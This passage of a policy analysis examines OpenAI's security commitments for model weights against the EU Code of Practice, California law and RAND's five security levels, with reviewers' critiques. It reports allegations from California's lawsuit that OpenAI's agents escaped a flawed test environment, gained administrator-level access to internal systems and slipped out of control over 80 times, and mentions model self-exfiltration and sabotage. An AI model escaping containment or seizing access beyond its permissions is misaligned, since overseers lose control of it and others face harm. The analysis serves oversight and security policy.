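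The Code still limits that freedom through an appendix of security objectives, most of which come with a measure for achieving them. A company can use a different measure if it achieves the same objective. Some of the measures are much more specific than OpenAI's 16 practices in Appendix C.3. Under one measure, a company must check at least every six months who and what has permission to access the weights, whereas OpenAI committed in 2025 only to regular reviews.

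The appendix's section on insider threats also covers "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models" and requires sandboxes to reduce the risk. OpenAI had removed self-exfiltration from its thresholds three months before the Code was published.

### OpenAI's document for regulators

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. California law requires OpenAI to follow this framework. For the EU, it is a public summary of a fuller "Safety & Security Framework".

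The split between the two documents affects which promises are enforceable. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The new document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides to deploy models, but it doesn't incorporate the High security standard or the rule about halting development at Critical capability. If OpenAI broke either commitment, the Attorney General would first have to show that the Act also covers the older document. The Attorney General could cite the Act's broad definition of a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI could answer that it has named a different document as its framework.

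In Section 3, on security, OpenAI reports that its security programme follows ISO 27001 and the related standards ISO 27017 (cloud services), ISO 27018 and ISO 27701 (both mainly on personal data). It lists ISO 27001 certification among its checks, which is a stronger claim than the "alignment" in the 2025 framework. It also commissions SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside auditor examines whether controls worked over a period of time.

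OpenAI then describes its security measures in four groups.

- **Unreleased weights.** Besides encryption, multi-party approval and detailed logs, OpenAI lists continuous monitoring and multi-factor authentication. It also restricts entry to the buildings that house the hardware, and inspects them.
- **Interface access.** This means reaching the weights through software that uses them, without opening the stored file. OpenAI limits such access to authorised staff, reviews it regularly, monitors it and restricts how fast anyone can use it. It adds that it "may" log the granting of access, which is an oddly weak promise about a basic record.
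- **Insider threats.** OpenAI screens and trains employees and contractors, and watches for unusual activity. Models run in sandboxes that block most outgoing connections unless someone has allowed them.
- **Assurance.** OpenAI tests its controls through red teaming, authorised break-ins, scans for known flaws and the outside audits. It also promises incident response "27/7/365", presumably meaning 24 hours a day.

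These headings match those of the last four parts of the Code's security appendix almost word for word. OpenAI has no separate heading for the appendix's first part, which covers general security. The Code usually calls weights "parameters".

| Part of the Code's appendix | Also in OpenAI's document | Missing from OpenAI's document |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor authentication | Zero trust, email filtering, rules on removable media, regular patching |
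| Unreleased parameters | Encryption, access controls, site inspections | A register of every copy's location; alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device; encryption keys held in a dedicated chip; hardware protection while the model runs, where appropriate |
| Interface access | Authorised staff only, regular reviews, rate limits | A maximum of six months between reviews; security checks of the software that can reach the weights; a limit on the number of people with less protected access |
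| Insider threats | Screening, training, sandboxes | Checks of training data for tampering |
| Security assurance | Outside assessments, red teaming, incident response | Integrity tests of staff; detection tools on all networks and devices |

Some of the missing measures, such as zero trust and patching, are in Appendix C.3. OpenAI may well take the others too, since its document is only a summary and its list is "non-exhaustive". But it would be useful for OpenAI to confirm publicly that it keeps a register of copies. Researchers produce many checkpoints when they train and test models, and a company that doesn't know where all its copies are can't be sure it has encrypted every one.

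OpenAI goes further than the Code's appendix in a few places. The appendix doesn't mention multi-party approval or require a default block on outgoing connections. Both measures would help against an intruder who has taken over one engineer's laptop.

### Three tiers but one set of security measures

OpenAI's document defines three tiers of capability each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It defines none for harmful manipulation. The second and third tiers for cyber offence repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word.

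OpenAI does not attach stronger security to higher tiers. A Tier 1 model, which might offer a hacker no more help than public sources do, falls under the same list of measures as a Tier 3 model that can attack hardened targets on its own. The Preparedness Framework also has only one written security standard, but it ties that standard to High capability and calls for another at Critical.

OpenAI's later conduct suggests that it didn't design its one set of security measures for the most dangerous tier. On 7 August 2026, ten weeks after publishing the document, it announced stronger protection for weights because Astra might have reached Critical capability. One set would be enough if it were designed for the most dangerous tier, though weaker models would then get more protection than they needed.

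Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, a company's framework must describe in general terms which safety and security measures each tier would require. The framework must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, which would help a security team prepare in time. OpenAI's public summary contains neither, though the fuller framework may.

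The Code requires the tiers for each risk to include at least one that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026, and Critical has practically the same definition as Tier 3, the highest in the document. Unless OpenAI has added a fourth tier to the fuller framework or revised the public one, it has no higher tier for which to plan stronger security.

### Which attackers OpenAI intends to stop

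OpenAI doesn't state a Security Goal in its public document. The closest it comes is an aim to protect critical assets from "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise", which almost any company could adopt. The document mentions insiders as a threat but doesn't specify any outside attackers. Under the Code, a Security Goal would have to name outside attackers, such as well-funded criminal gangs.

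The omission doesn't show that OpenAI is violating the Code. A company must describe its Security Goal in the Model Report that it gives to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, when it puts a model on the market. The Model Report must also explain how the company's measures meet the goal and include any available reports from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. The company can redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it. The AI Office may therefore know which attackers OpenAI is trying to stop, even though the public doesn't.

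### Who can enforce the rules

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the fines that the Act sets, although employees covered by its whistleblower rules can sue an employer that breaks those rules. A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its own framework, misleads the public about it, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident. For a company only just large enough to be covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. OpenAI earns far more, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably matter more than one fine.

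A dispute in February 2026 showed how vague wording can make such a case difficult. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the Act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that the Preparedness Framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this interpretation and had already called the wording ambiguous in the model's system card. Vague security commitments could cause the same problem. If a company has promised only "regular" reviews, the Attorney General would struggle to prove that it had broken that promise.

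In the EU, the duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. Article 101 of the AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI has made its Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU rules, and an American subsidiary responsible for California's.

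The EU's regulator can compare a company's security measures with a stated goal and a detailed appendix, while California's Attorney General has to rely mostly on what the company chose to write.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face incident. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not the frontier AI Act.

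The older laws have practical advantages for the state. The Act's enforcement section provides only for fines, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. The Act may also have been less useful because its definition of a critical safety incident depends mostly on death, injury or very large losses. The state could still use the Act through the Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful" business practices, since these can include violations of other statutes.

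Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that they had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical internal systems, and that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state claims OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

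These allegations are mainly about containing models. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Bonta's newsletter as saying that OpenAI "failed to keep its models secure", but the complaint's introduction doesn't allege that anyone stole weights. The claim about administrator access is the most relevant to theft, because an intruder who controlled critical systems would be much closer to obtaining the weights than one with an ordinary employee's login.

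OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the Attorney General. His point about other labs is fair, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

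The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. The fines could be very small or very large for OpenAI, depending on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the fines would total $400,000. If the court instead counted a violation for every customer OpenAI was found to have misled, the total would be far larger.

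A court order could matter more than any financial penalty. If the state wins, a judge could require OpenAI to isolate and monitor its models in particular ways, and penalize it for ignoring the order. OpenAI couldn't remove those requirements by revising its framework. The case could also force OpenAI to hand over internal documents, perhaps including the security requirements it set for Astra, which it never published in full.

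## How the requirements compare with RAND's security levels

RAND's five security levels are the nearest thing AI companies and regulators have to a common scale for protecting model weights. Neither version of OpenAI's framework names any of these levels, so placing its requirements on the scale requires inference. One can look at which attackers OpenAI promises to stop, or compare its security practices with the measures RAND lists for each level. The two methods give somewhat different answers.

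### How someone could reach the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, drawing on published cases and interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Some are familiar, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password or exploiting a flaw in outdated software. Others are more exotic, such as picking up the electromagnetic signals that computers give off, getting a trained agent hired by the company, or sending armed people into a data centre. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets.

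One unguarded route can be enough, such as an unencrypted copy of the weights that a researcher has left on a test server.

RAND asked its experts how likely different attackers were to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic security. The experts gave a crime syndicate a 60% to 80% chance of bribing or persuading an employee to help, but a lone hacker no more than 20%. They gave a crime syndicate at most a 20% chance of getting an agent hired, an ordinary state operation 40% to 60%, and a top-priority state operation more than 80%.

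RAND used these scores to help decide which defences belong at each level. It first placed each defence at the lowest level where the matching attacker had more than a 20% chance of success. Defences against bribery therefore start at the third level, and defences against planted employees at the fourth. RAND then adjusted the lists in discussion with the experts.

### Five attackers and five levels

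RAND calls its classes of attacker OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity", and its security levels SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop the class of attacker with the same number and all weaker classes.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Roughly what that attacker has | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | 128-bit encryption of weights; software updates within two weeks; a log of access to weights |
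| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; hardware security keys for logging in; an outside penetration test |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider's access | Software that lets staff use weights but makes copying them hard; background checks; two independent layers of security |
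| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, and the help of a state | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network; nobody works on the system alone; eight independent layers |

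An independent layer is one that should hold even if every other layer fails. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 must also have everything on the SL1 and SL2 lists.

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at a detailed standard for that level, followed in 2026.

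RAND didn't intend its lists as a certification standard for companies, and it doesn't specify which models need which level. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over some details of SL3, and disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A comparison with SL2 is therefore more reliable than one with SL4.

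The lists may also be out of date. RAND scored attackers' capabilities as of 2024 and warned that they could change substantially. A crime syndicate with access to a model like Astra could now collect unknown software flaws at a rate that RAND associated with states, and the 2024 SL3 measures might not stop such a group.

### Which attackers OpenAI promises to stop

OpenAI says it designed its security practices to protect against "external and internal adversaries". RAND leaves insiders out of the threats that SL2 should stop, and calls them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. It first includes them at SL3. If OpenAI intends its High security standard to protect against insiders, the standard should therefore aim for at least SL3.

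This is a lot to infer from one word. RAND's example of an insider is a senior member of the research team, who already has access to sensitive systems. OpenAI might have meant a contractor who looks at files out of curiosity. The word "external" is even less informative. And a company can "protect against" an attacker without expecting to stop them every time.

OpenAI's descriptions of possible thieves and attackers suggest different security levels for different models. The disinformation groups it treated as "relevant actors" in 2023 would have roughly OC2 hacking skill, although some have much more money than OC2 attackers. The mid-tier nation states that might want to steal GPT-5.6 could be as capable as OC4, where RAND puts many intelligence agencies. If OpenAI had matched its security to the likely thief, as in its 2023 scenarios, GPT-5.6 would have needed something like SL4.

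SL3 is still the most natural reading of the High security standard, because insiders are the only specific kind of attacker the standard mentions. Some other developers' safety frameworks were more specific by 2025. Google DeepMind's recommended particular RAND levels, and Anthropic's described which attackers its security should and shouldn't be expected to stop.

### Which of RAND's measures OpenAI requires

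The table below takes 22 measures from RAND's lists, favouring those that protect weights directly or that RAND describes precisely. "Present" means OpenAI's text includes the measure at about the strength RAND asks for. "Partly" means OpenAI names a similar measure but leaves out the strength or an important part. "Absent" means the text doesn't include the measure, although OpenAI may still use it.

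The last column adds the controls OpenAI announced for Astra in August 2026, including those it explained in its later post on pacing development.

| Level | RAND's measure | Appendix C.3 | With the Astra controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Keep weights only on servers, never on laptops | Absent | Absent |
| SL2 | Encrypt weights with 256-bit keys, held in a key management system | Partly: "data encryption" | Partly: names weights, but no strength |
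| SL2 | Require hardware security keys for access to weights | Partly: "hardware-backed security" for critical resources | Partly |
| SL2 | Install security updates within 7 days on staff devices and 21 days on production systems | Partly: "consistent patching" | Partly |
| SL2 | Pass an outside penetration test before treating the system as secure | Partly: outside audits, and penetration tests by unspecified testers | Partly |
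| SL2 | Keep qualified staff on call at all hours | Present | Present |
| SL2 | Pay outsiders who report flaws | Present | Present |
| SL2 | Review the security of suppliers | Present | Present |
| SL3 | Let staff use weights only through software that makes copying hard | Absent | Absent |
| SL3 | Let at most 20 people make copies of weights | Partly: access "strictly limited" | Partly |
| SL3 | Have two people approve changes to sensitive code, with no way around this | Partly: multi-person approval for critical infrastructure | Partly |
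| SL3 | Install critical updates within 2 days on staff devices and 7 days on production systems | Partly: "consistent patching" | Partly |
| SL3 | Give a well-funded outside red team staff logins and the system's code | Partly: red teaming, with no such conditions | Partly: adds continuous simulated attacks |
| SL3 | Run an insider threat programme, with background checks and repeated screening | Absent | Absent |
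| SL3 | Maintain two independent layers of security | Partly: "overlapping" layers | Partly: closer for networks |
| SL4 | Store weights on physically separate machines with a few controlled connections | Partly: divided networks and isolated workloads | Partly: stricter isolation of workloads |
| SL4 | Limit outgoing data in hardware, for example to 5% of the weights' size a year | Absent | Absent |
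| SL4 | Keep weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip | Absent | Absent |
| SL4 | Run software that continually tries to smuggle weights out | Absent | Partly: automated tests of network boundaries |
| SL4 | Match the controls in FedRAMP High | Partly: FedRAMP, with no level | Partly |
| SL4 | Employ about 100 security staff, at least ten with experience of state-level attacks | Absent | Absent |
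| SL4 | Maintain four independent layers of security | Partly: layers, with no number | Partly |

Appendix C.3 fully matches three of the eight SL2 measures, partly matches four and lacks one. It fully matches none of the seven measures at SL3 or the seven at SL4, but partly matches five at SL3 and three at SL4. Counting those three SL4 measures as partial matches is generous, since dividing a network with software, for example, falls far short of putting the weights on separate machines.

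The counts depend on which RAND measures the table includes. If it had included more of the ordinary office measures, such as shredding documents and separating the guest network, OpenAI would probably have scored lower at SL2, even though it almost certainly takes those measures.

The Astra controls change only one mark. OpenAI announced stronger encryption for weights but didn't specify its strength or say where it keeps the keys. Most of the isolation measures concern the environments where models run code more than the places where weights are stored. RAND's attackers are all people, so a measure designed to contain a model counts here only if it would also hinder a thief.

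The network barriers that OpenAI described among its new isolation measures are close to RAND's idea of independent layers, and they would slow down a human intruder as well as a model. RAND's test is whether each layer would hold if all the others failed, and OpenAI doesn't claim that its layers would.

The table also weakens the argument, based on OpenAI's wording, that the requirements match SL3. OpenAI promises protection from insiders in Appendix C.3 but omits two of RAND's main defences against them, software that makes copying hard and a staff screening programme. If the staff screening and rate limits in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework counted, both defences would move from "absent" to "partly" in the table. But OpenAI does not make either measure a condition of the High security standard.

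### Why the comparison gives a range

Most of the marks are "partly" because OpenAI names a practice without specifying how strong it must be, and RAND often includes the same practice at several levels with different strengths. Software updates are the clearest example. RAND allows two weeks to install them at SL1 (a month in difficult cases), seven days for staff devices at SL2, and two days for critical updates at SL3.

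Companies at SL2 and SL3 could both truthfully say that they practise "consistent patching", even if one leaves laptops vulnerable for longer. Suppose a software maker publishes a critical fix on Monday, and by Friday a criminal group has worked out from the fix how to attack unpatched computers. The SL3 company would have updated every staff laptop by Wednesday, but the SL2 company might have some vulnerable laptops until the following Monday.

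Limits on copying can differ by much more. RAND suggests limiting each researcher to 1 gigabyte of output a month as one way to let them run their own code on the weights safely. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need more than 80 years to copy a 1-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model, and 50 together would need 20 months. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief could manage with a tenth of the data or less, because compressed copies of models often work well. Copying a tenth would take one researcher about eight years and 50 researchers two months, which is still long enough for someone to notice.

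OpenAI says it also limits the rate of access, but it doesn't give the rate. If the limit were 1 gigabyte a second, a researcher could copy the whole model in 17 minutes.

Read strictly, Appendix C.3 doesn't guarantee even SL1, because a company could follow it and still take longer than two weeks to install an update. That reading is probably too harsh, since the document wasn't written to follow RAND's lists. If we include the Frontier Governance Framework and assume that every measure rated "partly" is carried out at RAND's full strength, OpenAI's published measures come close to SL3. They would still miss one SL2 requirement, because none of these documents prohibits keeping weights on laptops.

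OpenAI's requirements don't meet SL4, even under a generous interpretation of "layered security". They don't include hardware limits on outgoing data or encryption that protects the weights while a chip is using them.

Within that range, the wording of OpenAI's requirements is closest to SL2. SL2 is the only level where they fully match some of RAND's measures, and most of the SL2 measures they partly match are ordinary good practice that a large technology company would probably carry out properly.

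### The stronger measures OpenAI called for in 2024

OpenAI had considered measures from RAND's higher levels before it wrote the High security standard. Its post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (3 May 2024) describes six areas in which OpenAI wanted the industry to develop better protection.

The post begins by noting that a company selling access to a model has to keep the weights online, whereas a valuable secret key can be kept in a vault with no internet connection. The company also has to decrypt the weights before the model can answer anyone. An intruder who controls the computer where they are decrypted can then take them, however well the company encrypts its stored files.

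OpenAI's main answer was confidential computing, which extends encryption into the AI chips. The weights would stay encrypted until a chip loaded them, and only authorised parties' chips could decrypt them. A copy stolen from storage would therefore be nearly useless. RAND puts confidential computing at SL4, and its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important.

Several of OpenAI's other proposals also correspond to RAND's higher levels:

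- **Offline operation.** OpenAI wanted its most sensitive systems to be able to work without any connection to the internet or other untrusted networks. RAND requires tightly controlled connections at SL4 and a completely isolated network for most purposes at SL5.
- **Device bans.** People would not be able to take devices that store data into or out of a data centre. RAND bans digital devices near the weights at SL4.
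- **Two-person rules.** These prevent anyone from carrying out a sensitive task alone. RAND asks for two people to approve changes to sensitive code at SL3, and for supervision of everyone who works with the system at SL5.
- **Protection from the cloud provider.** Unauthorised engineers and technicians at the company that owns the computers should not be able to reach the weights. RAND rules out access by any third-party service at SL3.

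The post presents these as goals for research and investment, and OpenAI didn't commit to a date for any of them. A year later, OpenAI required only the more general versions in Appendix C.3, such as divided networks and data centre security. The appendix seems to draw on the post, because a sentence about possible AI security standards is identical in both. OpenAI therefore probably left out the stronger measures on purpose.

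OpenAI had good reason to leave out confidential computing. It described the technology for AI chips as "nascent" and warned that its success was "far from given". If OpenAI had required it in 2025 and the chips had turned out too slow or insecure, the company would have had to either break its own rule or stop work on every High model.

That reason doesn't apply to device bans or two-person rules, which the post lists among conventional methods. They would be inconvenient, but banks and military sites have long used such rules. Including either in Appendix C.3 would have given it a specific measure from RAND's higher levels that an auditor could check by visiting a data centre.

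The August 2026 announcements about Astra don't mention confidential computing, two-person rules in data centres or device bans either. If OpenAI publishes a Critical security standard, the 2024 list would be a sensible starting point.

### Outside estimates of OpenAI's level

Published estimates mostly concern AI companies' actual security practices, and they treat the leading companies as a group. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Lisa Thiergart pointed out that the companies' current levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". Thiergart also said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although companies would probably move them into data centres over time. Thiergart did not say which companies allow this, but any that do would fail one of the basic requirements of SL2.

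In 2024, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, gave a talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. A summary published with the written version puts most AI labs at SL2 to SL3 and estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. The summary gives the range in a single line, without comparing any company's measures with RAND's lists.

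*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article about models that companies use internally, is slightly more favourable, describing security at frontier AI companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It also mentions notable lapses, including a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. That incident is weak evidence against an SL3 rating now, because it happened years ago and a messaging system is a much easier target than the weights should be.

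A later RAND report adapts the five levels to algorithmic insights, which OpenAI called "algorithmic secrets" in 2023. This know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread among many people. RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the report's lower levels. It would be hard to say anything more definite without seeing inside the companies.

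The SL2 and SL3 estimates differ on whether a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee could steal the weights. A capable red team could settle this with a test attack, using $1 million and an ordinary employee's login. Neither estimate puts the leading companies at SL4. If OpenAI's security is still at SL3 or below, RAND would not expect it to stop a standard operation by a leading state hacking group, and Astra's weights are an obvious target for such an operation.

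## How outside reviewers judged the requirements

Outside reviewers have studied both versions of the Preparedness Framework, and the latest major review came out in July 2026. Most gave OpenAI some credit for writing the framework, but those who looked at its security requirements mostly found them too ordinary or too vague. The reviewers judged only documents and did not inspect OpenAI's systems or try to steal its weights, so a bad review is good evidence that OpenAI has promised little but only weak evidence that its security is poor.

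### Things OpenAI should have been doing already

The 2023 framework's cybersecurity category covered models attacking other people's systems. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to put more emphasis on theft of the model itself, as Anthropic had. OpenAI said it "might" need three measures. Mowshowitz objected to the word "might" and called the measures a bare minimum for a model with dangerous powers of persuasion, autonomy or hacking. He thought OpenAI should have restricted access to the weights several years earlier and, since it hadn't, should do so immediately. He argued that OpenAI had the most to lose from a theft because its models were the most capable at the time, and that this was true even if the stolen model was safe to release.

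Mowshowitz thought an air gap (no connection to any outside network) was an obvious minimum for a model that could carry out highly effective cyberattacks. An air gap would rule out selling access to the model, so the advice makes more sense for one still in training. The isolation rules OpenAI announced for Astra in August 2026 restrict connections but don't require an air gap.

OpenAI addressed the complaint about "might" in 2025 by writing that it "will require" the practices in Appendix C.3. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz then objected that a company building models that strong should already be following most of them, and that many of the High requirements were "not, in my view, all that high". OpenAI also needed these practices in place before a dangerous model existed, because a thief could steal the model before the test results were in.

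This criticism is largely right. Thirteen of the 16 practices go no further than what a competent security department would do to protect customer data. If carried out properly, they would still block many of the familiar routes to the weights, such as a stolen password. The criticism is most serious where it concerns thieves with the skill and patience to get past ordinary defences.

Mowshowitz also noticed that every precaution in the 2025 framework made business sense, and found none that OpenAI would be taking at a loss for the sake of safety. For security this is partly reassuring, because the weights are among OpenAI's most valuable assets and the company would want to protect them without any framework. But its commercial interest extends only to its own losses. If a thief used a stolen model to shut down a country's hospitals, most of the harm would fall on other people. OpenAI therefore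 has a reason to spend less on preventing theft than the public would want, and a safety framework should require the additional protection.

### No stated level of protection

AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, reviewed the 2025 version in the month it came out. It found the directions in Appendix C.3 fine, but concluded that nobody could judge a company's security from principles such as least privilege. It wanted OpenAI to say which attackers its defences should and shouldn't stop, to publish the results of test attacks, and to share its record of security incidents. It also suggested a stronger principle, that downloading the weights should be very hard even for staff.

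Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, quantified the same complaint in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, revised 2026). They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could range from 0%, for not mentioning the subject, to 100%, for meeting the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". The version of OpenAI's framework that they scored is still in force.

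OpenAI scored 33% overall, just behind Anthropic's 34% and well above the median of 18%. The criteria describe an ideal that no AI company meets, so these scores are less damning than they would be in an exam. A company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion would still score only 54%.

The scores that concern security are more informative:

| What the criterion asks for | OpenAI | A higher score elsewhere |
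|---|---|---|
| A description of what security must achieve at each capability level | 10% | G42, 90% |
| The same in measurable terms | 0% | Google DeepMind, 50% |
| Precisely defined security measures | 50% | Amazon, 90% |
| Proof that the measures are enough | 25% | Amazon, 50% |
| Outside verification that the measures are enough | 25% | None |
| Outside review of how the company checks that its safeguards still work | 50% | None |
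| External audit | 50% | G42, 90% |

Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 10% for describing what its security must achieve, the lowest score of any company. They recognised that OpenAI lists security practices and requires them at High capability, but found no statement of what would count as sufficient. They gave OpenAI 75% on the equivalent question about misuse, the highest score of any company. The framework sets out three ways misuse safeguards can succeed: users can't get the dangerous help, monitors catch them before they do too much harm, or only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI did not include similar criteria for theft, although it could have done so in the same appendix.

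G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, states in its framework that criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups should be highly unlikely to obtain its model weights. SaferAI helped write that framework, as the study discloses, so it isn't surprising that it fits SaferAI's criteria. The goal may be unrealistic, since RAND doubted in 2024 that any company could yet keep out the most capable states. Even so, a red team could test G42's defences against it, whereas OpenAI has set no comparable goal.

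Amazon did best on the security measures themselves, describing them over nearly three pages and naming its encryption standards. OpenAI's combined score for security measures was 40%, the same as Anthropic's and well below Amazon's 74%. This score is a weighted average, with 60% for how precisely a company defines its measures and 40% for its proof that they are enough. If a company's score for outside verification is higher than that average, the outside score counts instead. A company could therefore keep all the details secret and still do very well if it let qualified outsiders confirm that its security was strong enough.

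The overall score is a poor measure of security because the criteria on security goals and measures make up only about 6% of the total weight. If OpenAI had scored zero on all of them, its overall score would have fallen from 33% to about 31%, and it would still have come second.

Another limit is that the study measures only whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company can score well with a precise description of weak security. The scores also depend on judgement, although SaferAI published its reasoning for each one. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so the scores in the study may not be its latest. Other comparisons don't use scores. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, for example, describes what the companies' frameworks share.

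### Does the framework guarantee anything?

In September 2025, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, made a more sweeping criticism. They borrowed their method from affordance theory, which studies how objects make some actions easier and others harder. A speed bump discourages fast driving, for example, while a locked gate refuses entry. They treated the framework as an object of this kind and sorted its effects with six verbs:

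- It **demands** an action if people have no way around it.
- It **requests** an action if it asks for it but people can decline.
- It **encourages** or **discourages** something that people may already want to do.
- It **refuses** an action by making it impossible.
- It **allows** an action if it leaves people free to choose.

Because the same sentence can affect people differently, Coggins and colleagues looked at three decision-makers: OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They classified many of the framework's provisions as requests and none as demands. The framework requests that the SAG recommend safeguards for models with High or Critical capability, but allows the leadership to reject the recommendations. The only action their tables list as refused is the SAG blocking a decision by the leadership.

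The reviewers didn't rate the security appendix, but one can apply their method to it. One of its firmest sentences begins "Employees must authenticate using multi-factor authentication". For an engineer trying to log in, this may well work as a demand, but only because the login software won't accept a password alone. For OpenAI's leadership, it is only a request, because they could order an exception, accept the extra risk or delete the sentence from the next version. The board's committee can ask questions about an exception, and the board can reverse it, but the text doesn't require either to act. The appendix also says OpenAI "may require additional approvals" for access to models, which is weaker because it only allows OpenAI to do so.

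The method is good at separating "must" from "may" but less good at separating precise rules from vague ones. For example, it classifies both OpenAI's vague promise to embrace zero trust principles and its checkable rule on multi-factor authentication as requests. The SaferAI scores are more useful for telling precise rules from vague ones.

The conclusion that the framework guarantees nothing is correct, but it would apply to almost any voluntary policy that its author can change. Coggins and colleagues largely accept this, since they argue that the public needs stronger rules than the industry's own. California's law now makes some companies' voluntary commitments closer to binding, though it may not cover Appendix C.3.

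A lack of guarantees also doesn't show what a company will do. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra at considerable cost, although the framework it wrote would have allowed it to do much less. The finding is best understood as a warning against relying on the text, especially when following it becomes much more expensive.

### A grade that leaves out the weights

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the reviews. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence about nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The experts graded the companies from A+ to F in six areas, weighing the 37 indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

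OpenAI scored 2.28 on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. This was a C, down from a C+ the previous winter, and it placed OpenAI second behind Anthropic. (The grade appears as a C+ in one sentence of the full report, but as a C in both the table of grades and the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary.) OpenAI's safety framework alone got a C+, compared with a B- for Anthropic's and a C for Google DeepMind's.

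None of these grades measures how well OpenAI protects its weights. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess what companies invest in that kind of security because they rarely disclose it. One of the four indicators behind the framework grade covers protection against theft along with other safeguards, but the institute doesn't publish a separate grade for that indicator. OpenAI's C+ therefore doesn't show what the experts thought of Appendix C.3.

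The experts credited Google DeepMind with sound use of RAND's security levels, but the institute's summary includes no similar praise for OpenAI. Their recommendations for OpenAI include setting measurable thresholds, ending the leadership's power to override the SAG, and assessing internal risks before staff use a model widely. The last recommendation is relevant to theft because OpenAI told the institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, when many employees could have been working with the model. OpenAI deserves some credit for being the only company to disclose this timing.

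Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on a different finding, that the largest companies had weakened important commitments while their models became more powerful. In OpenAI's case, one of the experts pointed to the marginal-risk clause. The index and the SaferAI study are not independent verdicts on the framework, because the institute's experts chose their own grades but used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

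The grades also predate the Hugging Face incident and Astra. The experts might now lower OpenAI's grade for losing control of its agents, or raise it for slowing its research afterwards.

### What reviewers welcomed

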